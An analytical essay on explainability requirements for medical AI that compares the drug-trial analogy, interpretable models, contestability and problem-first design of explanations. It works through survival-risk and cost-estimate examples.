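Opponents of requiring explanations often point out that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Blackman and Veerapen cite the usual examples, including paracetamol, metformin, many antidepressants and, beyond drugs, gastric bypass surgery. Opponents argue that if trials are enough for these treatments, they should be enough for an AI system.

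One critic in their review replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows the reasons for the prescription, and would not prescribe it to a patient whose age or ethnicity was barely represented in the trials. With a black box, the doctor does not know which factors counted. This reply confuses knowing whom a drug was tested on with knowing how it works. The doctor who prescribes lithium knows only the first, and a radiologist can know the same about software that reads scans if the manufacturer reports whom it was tested on.

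Another objection is that trial results carry over from one hospital to another more reliably for drugs than for AI. A lithium tablet is the same everywhere, while a model's accuracy can change with the scanner or the patients. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. AI does differ from drugs in this way, but a heatmap would not have made those images gradable. The remedy is to test the system at each hospital and keep monitoring it.

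Cinà and colleagues compare AI with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because someone has to understand how they can fail. For software that a doctor uses directly, this comparison is better than the one with drugs. It supports training doctors in the known ways a system fails, which Article 14 already covers in part, but it doesn't show that doctors need an explanation of every result, since a radiographer doesn't get one for every X-ray.

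Anyone who uses the comparison with drugs to excuse AI from explanation should also hold it to the same standard of evidence as a drug, which supporters of the comparison don't always acknowledge. Regulators normally expect a new drug to have been tested in patients against a placebo or another treatment. Most medical AI studies report accuracy on past records, and few test it on outside data.

### Requiring interpretable models

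Rudin rejects the choice between a validated black box and a black box with an explanation attached. A black box offers no advantage if an interpretable model is just as accurate. Rudin suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

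The milder rule would take little effort and put the burden of proof in the right place. It might often favour the readable model for risk scores, as the comparison of scorecards with random forests in intensive care suggests. The stricter rule is harder to enforce, because someone has to decide how hard the manufacturer must look for a readable model and whether a model that is one percentage point less accurate still counts as performing equally well. Cinà and colleagues also prefer a simple model where possible, but would settle the trade-off case by case.

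Rudin's argument is little help to the biopsy patient, because nobody can write a short scorecard for the pixels of a lung scan. A system could instead measure the nodule's size, edges and growth and add up points for each. The patient and doctor could read the total, though a neural network would probably still have to make the measurements.

### Grounds for contesting a decision

Patients need some explanation to challenge a decision. BEUC cites a second judgment, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court of Justice said that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. BEUC concludes that an explanation should help people recognise errors, discrimination and breaches of the AI Act.

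How much explanation is needed depends on the decision. Even without knowing how the software works, the patient can refuse the biopsy or ask a second radiologist to read the scan. If the biopsy causes an injury and finds no cancer, a dispute would probably be about whether the radiologist took reasonable care and whether the hospital used the software as intended. The manufacturer's instructions, the test results and the stored output would be useful evidence. A heatmap would be poor evidence, since another method might highlight a different area.

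A patient whom software has placed low in a queue or left out of a screening programme is in a weaker position, because there is no scan for a second doctor to read and the software's criteria may be the whole reason for the decision. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources. The argument is strong here, because a patient who knows the criteria and the data can find an error, such as a wrong date of birth, or object to an unfair rule. An interpretable model would serve this purpose far better than a post-hoc explanation, which might leave out the criterion that mattered.

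A woman who suspects that her sex lowered her priority cannot confirm it from an explanation of her own case, because detecting discrimination requires comparing many patients. Under BEUC's proposed procedure, she could first ask for an explanation and then complain to a supervisory authority, which is better placed to obtain the records needed for that comparison.

### How far a requirement could go

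Blackman and Veerapen find the case against black boxes that act on their own compelling, but conclude that it does not extend to all unexplainable medical AI. They argue that many authors wrongly assume that using an AI system means letting it decide, or using nothing else. They point out that doctors also diagnose "idiopathic" diseases, whose cause is unknown, and that patients can still give informed consent to treatment. This comparison is persuasive for consent, since the biopsy patient mainly needed to know the risks, the likely benefit and the alternatives.

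The argument assumes that the doctor exercises independent judgment. Ankolekar cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions drew radiologists at every level of experience towards the wrong diagnosis. A hospital where doctors nearly always agree with the software is close to letting it decide, even if a doctor signs every report. Regulators could check for this by measuring how often doctors overrule the software when it is wrong.

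Cinà and colleagues defend explainable AI but concede that the field may be too immature for guidelines to require particular techniques. They suggest letting manufacturers choose a technique and requiring them to justify the choice. For the scan reader, "heatmaps are widely used" would be a weak justification. A much stronger one would be evidence that radiologists who saw the heatmap rejected more of the software's false alarms without missing more cancers.

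## Proposals for defining the problem before choosing a method

A manufacturer who has to justify an explanation technique must first say what the explanation is for. Korica, El Gayar and Pang (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, complained that researchers tended to skip this step. They said researchers started from the model and set aside the concrete problem, and so treated a model of a patient's survival the same way as a calculation of a hospital procedure's cost.

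Korica and colleagues wrote that healthcare still needed standards for explanations, measures of their quality, and agreement on safety and accountability. They said developers also had to work out how closely different people should interact with a model, and how explanations would fit into clinical routines and hospital computer systems. Most of these challenges have no general answer. For instance, the acceptable level of safety depends on whether a mistake would result in a death or the loss of a few hundred euros.

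Korica and colleagues asked whether it would help to start from a specific problem and automate part of the remaining work. They based the idea on AutoML (automated machine learning), in which software tries many models and settings and keeps the ones that score best. Given a well-defined problem, similar software might find suitable models, tune them and their explanations, and help choose the metrics, identify the stakeholders and set the level of safety and accountability. It might also suggest how to fit the result into clinical work.

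AutoML is difficult to apply to explanations because it needs a score to compare candidates. It can score predictive models by how often they are right, but explanations usually have no reference answer. If the score were the loss of accuracy after deleting highly ranked inputs, the search would favour explanations that assign importance to suppressor variables. If it were doctors' ratings, the search would favour persuasive explanations. Someone has to define a correct explanation before the search can start. The people accountable for any harm also have to decide what level of safety is required, and software cannot find that level by trial and error.

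A more limited program could still save work. For a question about one patient, it could rule out global rankings and run the developers' chosen tests on the remaining methods.

### Two tasks side by side

Suppose one model estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying in hospital, and another estimates what a hip replacement will cost the hospital. The table describes one plausible use of each.

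| | Survival model | Cost calculation |
|---|---|---|
| User | Intensive-care doctor | Finance officer |
| Decision | Whether to change the treatment | How much to budget |
| Stakes | The patient may die | The hospital may overspend |
| Time | Minutes | Days |
| Question | Which causes of this risk can I treat? | Why is this estimate above average? |
| An explanation is correct if | Treating the factors it names would lower the risk of death | The amounts it lists match what the hospital pays and add up to the difference |
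| Test | Trials of treatments, or simulated patients with known causes | Comparison with invoices |

A SHAP chart suits this cost calculation. Say the average hip replacement costs €8,000 and the estimate for one patient is €9,400. The chart might show €900 extra for a special implant and €700 for two more nights in hospital, less €200 for a short operation. These add up to the €1,400 difference, and the finance officer can check each amount against an invoice. When a model simply adds up separate items, each item's Shapley value is its cost for this patient minus its average cost, which is what the officer wanted to know.

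The shares in the survival model's chart would also add up, but the doctor could not conclude from a large share for lactate that lowering it would help.

Attribution suits the cost calculation only because the model adds up items that the hospital pays for. If the model instead predicted the bill from the patient's age and past admissions, age would not be an item on the bill and could be a suppressor.

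The subject of a model therefore doesn't define the problem precisely enough. A hospital manager might use the same survival model to check whether a unit has more deaths than expected. The manager would need to compare predicted and actual deaths, but wouldn't need an explanation of any patient's score. Combi and colleagues give another example from intensive care, where a doctor monitoring a patient live has to recognise how the patient's vital signs relate to an alarm. Staff who analyse the same system's records later may need to know how it works internally, because they have to relate its unexpected results to medical knowledge.

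### How methods came before their purposes

Haufe and colleagues call research "algorithm-first" when researchers choose a method before defining the problem. Because researchers also choose the datasets, models and experiments they report, an apparent success may be a coincidence. The reasoning can also be circular. The inventors of LIME, for example, did not define which features it should highlight, so in effect a feature was important if LIME highlighted it.

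In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) finds a common pattern in the history of three families of methods. Researchers introduce a method in a simple setting, without guarantees that matter for real tasks. Later experiments cast doubt on the method, and further experiments cast doubt on the earlier ones, until nobody can say which version of the method suits which task.

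Researchers who invented heatmap methods compared them mostly by eye, and the paper that introduced SmoothGrad stated that there was no ground truth for a more rigorous comparison. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so there was no real relationship between image and label for it to learn. Many methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps of the digits, and only two fully passed the study's tests. Other researchers later showed that the result of such a test also depends on the task and the network, so failing it does not prove that a method ignores the model.

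A similar dispute arose over attention weights, which language models use to give some words more influence than others. Chaszczewicz describes a model that was given the text "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and asked where Sandra was. Its attention was on the second "garden". When researchers moved the attention to the first "garden", the output hardly changed, which suggested that the weights did not explain the answer. Critics replied that the researchers had altered the weights separately for each example and so had not produced a complete alternative model. Other researchers found that attention explained more in some language tasks than in others.

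This history is good evidence that methods without a defined task run into trouble, but it does not show that defining a task prevents it. Chaszczewicz's third case, on networks that analyse graphs such as the linked atoms of a molecule, suggests some caution. The first explanation method designed for these networks had a reference answer, because its inventors planted small patterns in artificial graphs and checked whether the method found them. Chaszczewicz still reports the same roadblocks as in the other two cases. Finding a planted pattern is a precise problem, but it may not be one that any user has.

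### Six steps from need to test

Haufe and colleagues propose that developers work in this order:

1. Find out what the users and other stakeholders in a particular use case need to know.
2. Turn those needs into formal problems with stated requirements.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data for which the correct explanation is known.
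6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

A project that chooses its algorithm first starts at step 3 and skips the first two steps. Skipping step 2 matters most, because without it steps 4 and 5 can't be checked against anything. In the cost calculation, "explain the estimate" becomes a formal problem once the developer states that the amounts must match the hospital's payments and add up to the difference.

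Haufe and colleagues put robustness, fairness, well-calibrated uncertainty and agreement with human knowledge in the last step. This order helps guard against methods that give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

The six steps also don't include an experiment on whether explanations help people make better decisions. Haufe and colleagues have good reason to distrust human judgment as a test of whether an explanation is correct, but whether it is useful is a separate question. In Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, explanations with mostly correct clinical content led participants to accept wrong findings. A method could pass all six steps and still have this effect. Healthcare would need a seventh step, a controlled experiment with the intended users.

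### Taking the survival model through the steps

In the first step, a doctor might ask what is driving a patient's risk of death. The developer asks what the doctor would do with the answer, and the doctor says they would treat the cause. The doctor therefore needs to know which factors, if treated, would lower that risk. Age and metastatic cancer may both add many points to a risk score, but age can be excluded because nobody can treat it.

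For the second step, take lactate as the factor. The developer could define the quantity the doctor needs as

$$\Delta = P(\text{death} \mid x,\ do(\text{lactate normal})) - P(\text{death} \mid x)$$

where *x* is the patient's current readings and *do* means that a treatment brings lactate back to normal. Δ is the change in the patient's risk. The model can supply only a different quantity, the change in its output when someone types in a normal value:

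$$f(x \text{ with normal lactate}) - f(x)$$

For the toy patient with high lactate and low blood pressure, this is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

The work stalls at the third step. Suppose the toy model is accurate, so that among patients with low blood pressure, 60 in 100 die if their lactate is high and 20 in 100 if it is normal. At least two explanations fit these records. In one, lactate itself damages the organs, and bringing it back to normal would save 40 of every 100 patients with high lactate (Δ = −0.4). In the other, poor circulation both raises lactate and kills, while lactate does no harm, so lowering lactate alone would save nobody (Δ = 0). Because both explanations fit equally well, no calculation on these records can show which is correct.

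Haufe and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Karimi and colleagues, who study algorithmic recourse, the search for the smallest set of interventions on the inputs that would change a model's output as desired. Karimi and colleagues defined the problem using a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. They showed that solving it generally requires perfect knowledge of those equations, which observational data alone cannot provide. They also developed methods that need only partial knowledge. But recourse aims to change the model's output, so even a perfect solution could recommend suppressing a symptom.

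The missing knowledge has to come from outside the hospital's records. A randomised trial can estimate a treatment's average effect without a complete causal model, but only for patients like those in the trial. Experts could also draw a diagram of causes, and the developer could use it to simulate patients for step 5. This would test whether the method computes the right answer from the diagram, but the method would still mislead doctors if the diagram were wrong.

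Getting stuck at this step is useful if it happens early, because the developer learns before building anything that no SHAP chart computed from this model can answer the doctor's question. The hospital can then look for trials of the treatment, or the developer can return to the first step and look for a need that the model can meet.

One such need is to know whether a laboratory error could have caused the alert. If the system alerts the doctor when the predicted risk exceeds 0.5, the formal problem is whether the model's output would stay above 0.5 if lactate were normal. The method is to run the model again with a normal value, which requires no explanation algorithm. The new output is 0.2, so the alert depends on the lactate reading and the doctor may want to repeat the blood test. The mathematical analysis is trivial because the method directly computes the output in question, and a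 few hand-calculated cases would be enough for step 5.

### Other ways of describing the problem

By 2026, many researchers wanted to start from users. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) ask what an explanation must enable a clinician, patient or organisation to understand and do. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* proposes a five-phase development process driven by stakeholders, and attributes earlier failures to a preference for technical optimisation. These proposals differ in how much they would resolve for the developer of the survival model.

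The 2022 manifesto is the most thorough about the clinical setting. Combi and colleagues want developers to begin by modelling the patient's path through care: who makes each decision and when, how staff collect the data, and why some data are missing. For lactate, a developer might discover that doctors order the test mainly when they are worried, so a missing value is a sign of lower risk. They suggest adapting CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects that runs from understanding an organisation's goals to putting a system into use. They observe that textbooks cover the middle of this process well but often give little attention to the goals, the data's origins and the final use.

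Combi and colleagues define explainability as the overlap of four qualities: users can anticipate the system's results, understand how it works, operate it easily and find that it meets their needs. The last quality excludes some models that would meet the other three. A model might accurately predict readmission after surgery from sex and postcode but be useless for reducing readmissions, because the hospital can change neither. But the definition does not require anyone to state what a correct explanation would be, which is the main demand in Haufe and colleagues' second step. The two proposals complement each other well because the manifesto gives much more detail on how to carry out the first step.

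*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items for researchers to assess and report. The first is the purpose of the explanation. Others include whether the explanation is relevant to the clinical task, agrees with expert reasoning, supports action, and captures causes. Clinicians rate some of these items on four-point scales, for example from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Where a reference answer exists, researchers also report the share of explanations that are correct.

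The checklist would reveal the survival model's main weakness. Brankovic and colleagues write that SHAP and LIME do not establish causes, and that their explanations cannot reliably guide decisions in intensive care, where vital signs are closely interrelated. But the items after the first are nearly the same for every purpose. A high rating for agreement with expert reasoning may reassure a doctor checking a familiar pattern but be irrelevant to a researcher looking for a new one.

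Brankovic and colleagues advise that dashboards for end users show only highly relevant variables that clinicians can act on, but this could make an explanation misleading. Their example of a less useful variable is length of hospital stay, which is associated with deterioration but which clinicians cannot change. If length of stay accounted for 0.20 of a risk score and a treatable low oxygen level for 0.05, a dashboard that showed only the oxygen level would give the doctor something to act on but hide most of the reason for the score. The checklist allows length of stay as optional context, but in this case the doctor would need it. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and expect a Delphi panel to develop it further.

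Several proposals classify explanations so that developers can match them to tasks. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) sort methods by three features (property, dependency and scope) and present the result as a practical guide for matching. Such a guide can help only if a suitable method already exists. None of the listed methods would suit the doctor's question about treatment, whereas Haufe and colleagues' process allows for designing a new one.

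*Framework for Classifying Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Algorithms in Clinical Medicine* starts from the step in a patient's care that an algorithm supports, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. That step determines who is best placed to judge the explanation and limits how much the explanation can help. If perfect decisions at one step would save 2 more patients in 1,000, no explanation used at that step can save more than that. A hospital could use this limit to decide which problems are worth defining formally.

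*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes users' needs for explanation by depth, using layers inspired by Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. It separates explanations of a single prediction from explanations of a set of predictions. The layers leave out method and format so that a user can say how deep an explanation should go before anyone proposes a heatmap. Radiologists tried this approach while using PET-CT scans to determine how far lung cancer had spread.

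The framework in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* comes closest to a falsifiable theory. It describes each case by the clinical task, the type of data, the type of explanation, the measures of success, and constraints such as time pressure and the clinician's expertise. It is meant to predict when a type of explanation will improve decisions, so that prospective studies can test those predictions. One useful prediction would be that written reasons help specialists more than beginners on the same cases.

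### Reasoning tasks and functional tasks

Raghupathi (2026), in *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, argues that the need for explanation depends on the task. Clinical reasoning tasks, such as diagnosis and the choice of treatment, need explanations because a clinician has to combine the output with other knowledge and answer for the decision. For functional tasks that keep a hospital running, such as scheduling and stock control, he considers it enough to monitor performance.

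Raghupathi turns this into three levels of risk, based on how far the AI determines a patient's care, whether its errors are reversible, and how regulators classify it. Diagnosing cancer and predicting death in intensive care are at the highest level and need comprehensive explanations. Sepsis warnings and triage tools are at the middle level, where a clinician needs to know why an alert appeared. Scheduling and image preparation are at the lowest. At every level, emergencies such as cardiac arrest are an exception, and staff should act first and study the explanation afterwards.

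This scheme would correctly separate Korica and colleagues' two examples, with the survival model in the highest level and the cost calculation probably in the lowest. It would also stop developers from adding heatmaps to software that only needs to work reliably.

But an explanation may not be possible even when the stakes are high. Raghupathi's scheme requires a comprehensive explanation of the survival model, yet the model cannot provide the part the doctor most wants. A developer could add a SHAP chart, a list of similar patients and a page of text without answering the doctor's question.

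The boundary between reasoning and function is also less clear than it seems. Raghupathi argues that a poor appointment time is inconvenient but does no direct harm, yet a scheduling system that delays a cancer scan by two months could lead to a death. If a hospital used predicted costs to decide which patients get extra care, the cost calculation would also affect treatment. The same software would then need a different explanation, perhaps one for the patient. Classifying each decision is therefore safer than classifying each type of software.

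Combi and colleagues also suggest that audits and randomised trials may be enough, without explanation, when an AI system does not make decisions automatically, and that a specialist may need only a system with certified performance. They are less clear in their conclusion, where they answer "yes" to whether explainability is always needed, but adjusted to the user's needs at particular times. The six steps can resolve this case by case, since the first may show that users need only test results.

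### When needs change during use

What users want may change soon after a developer defines the problem. Combi and colleagues expect occasional users to want frequent explanations and experienced users to want them mainly for rare or unexpected results. Needs can also change within minutes, as they did for the physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study.

*Explainable AI in medicine* follows a stroke patient through a simplified course of treatment and concludes that explanations should depend on the context and the user. Developers would have to build either several systems or one that detects the context automatically. The second option adds a source of error, because a system that mistakes a specialist for a trainee may give an explanation that is correct but doesn't answer the specialist's question.

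This is a good argument against defining the problem only once, but a weaker one against defining it at all, because a doctor who asks three successive questions has three problems, and each can have its own criterion. The doctor could also choose the question from a short menu, so the system would not have to guess it. The main drawback is in testing, because a developer who adds a fourth question after a year cannot rely on the tests of the first three.

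### When the formal problem is the wrong one

A precise definition may also fail to capture what the user meant. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rose from 0.30 yesterday to 0.45 today, and the doctor asks what is driving it. The average risk is 0.08. Age contributed 0.20 on both days, while lactate's contribution rose from 0.02 to 0.17. If "driving" means the largest contribution today, the answer is age. If it means the change since yesterday, the answer is lactate. If it means the cause of the patient's illness, the answer may be an infected catheter, which is not among the model's inputs.

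A method could compute any of these correctly and pass every mathematical test, even if the doctor meant another. Haufe and colleagues accept that there is no ready way to formally validate a formal definition. They recommend that people from several professions work together to assess the needs and write the definition, seeking consensus.

Agreement on a definition is a weak safeguard if the wording is ambiguous. A better check is to write out the answer for a few past patients under each possible definition, before building the method, and ask doctors which answer they wanted. For the example above, this would take a few minutes and show that "driving" has three meanings. The check would be much harder if the developer chose the method first, because they may never have written down what the numbers should mean.

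### The work of solving problems separately

Five groups of users, four clinical tasks and three types of data make 60 combinations. If each needed its own interviews, definition, method and tests, few developers would have the resources. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, a study of mobile health apps, found that limited resources were already hindering developers from providing explanations. Raghupathi warns that systems designed for narrow uses waste resources, although he argues that no simple universal solution can suit such varied problems.

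There are probably far fewer distinct problems than combinations of users and predicted outcomes. The question "Would this alert disappear if one reading were wrong?" has the same form whether the alert predicts death, sepsis or kidney failure, and the same short program can answer it. Defining the problem formally makes such similarities easier to see. User tests might still have to differ, because a nurse and a surgeon could respond differently to the same correct answer.

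A shared minimum standard would reduce the work further. *Clinical XAI* (2026) proposes a tiered standard for all types of data. Above the minimum, researchers would measure effects on decisions, including accuracy, time and confidence, and then effects on use and patients' outcomes. A common standard makes studies easier to compare, and its upper tiers supply the experiments with users that the six steps lack. However, it cannot define a correct explanation for a particular question, so a developer would need both the standard and the six steps.

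Brobbey and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how much detail different roles in hospital operations need. Even the first of the six steps is therefore incomplete for those roles, and a developer who chose a method now would have to guess what they need.

### One language model for many questions

General-purpose language models seem to make separate definitions unnecessary, because a doctor can ask the same model about a risk score, then about treatment, and then for a simpler version for the family. *Explainable AI in medicine* argued that models like ChatGPT mostly lacked three things needed for real dialogue: a picture of the other person, the ability to plan towards a goal, and the use of earlier parts of the conversation. Newer models are much better at the last two, so these two gaps are no longer the strongest reasons for doubt.

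A language model may be able to answer whether lowering lactate helps patients, which the survival model could not. The hospital's records are not enough to answer this, but the language model's training data includes medical literature that reports randomised trials. Its answer would be medical advice, which the doctor should judge by the trials it cites, and would not explain how the survival model reached its score. To explain the score, the language model would have to run the survival model with different inputs. Otherwise, it might produce a plausible but unfounded explanation.

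Defining the problem first is still useful for evaluating a language model, even though one model can serve many tasks, because each test needs a specific question and a criterion for a correct answer. A good result on "Why is this estimate above average?" is little evidence that the model can answer "What should I treat?".

Agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, raise some new questions and make others easier to answer. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* had to adapt older classifications provisionally to describe them. It separates explanations of the process, such as reasoning traces, from explanations of the mechanism, such as feature attribution. Some questions about the process have answers that can be checked. For example, a complete log of an agent's actions can show a pharmacist whether the agent opened the allergy list before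 recommending a drug. Finding out whether the allergies affected the recommendation requires a separate test, because the log cannot show it.

### Comparing the two orders of work

The case for problem-first development rests mainly on the failures of existing methods. Haufe and colleagues also point to earlier work, such as Karimi and colleagues' formal definition of recourse, that could count as successful partial implementations of individual steps, but they say the research community still has to develop and refine the whole process. Korica and colleagues likewise pose their idea of automation as a question. Neither the failures of existing methods nor the partial implementations can show that a team would produce more useful explanations by defining the problem first.

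An experiment could test this directly. Several pairs of teams would receive the same survival model, budget and access to doctors. In each pair, one team would start with a standard method such as SHAP and design the best display it could, while the other would follow the six steps. New doctors would then use the results on past patients, including some for whom the model was wrong. The researchers would compare the doctors' decisions and the hours each team had spent. They would need several pairs because one talented designer could decide the result of a single comparison. They would also have to let the problem-first teams deliver a box for retyping laboratory values, or a page of test results, if that was what the doctors needed.
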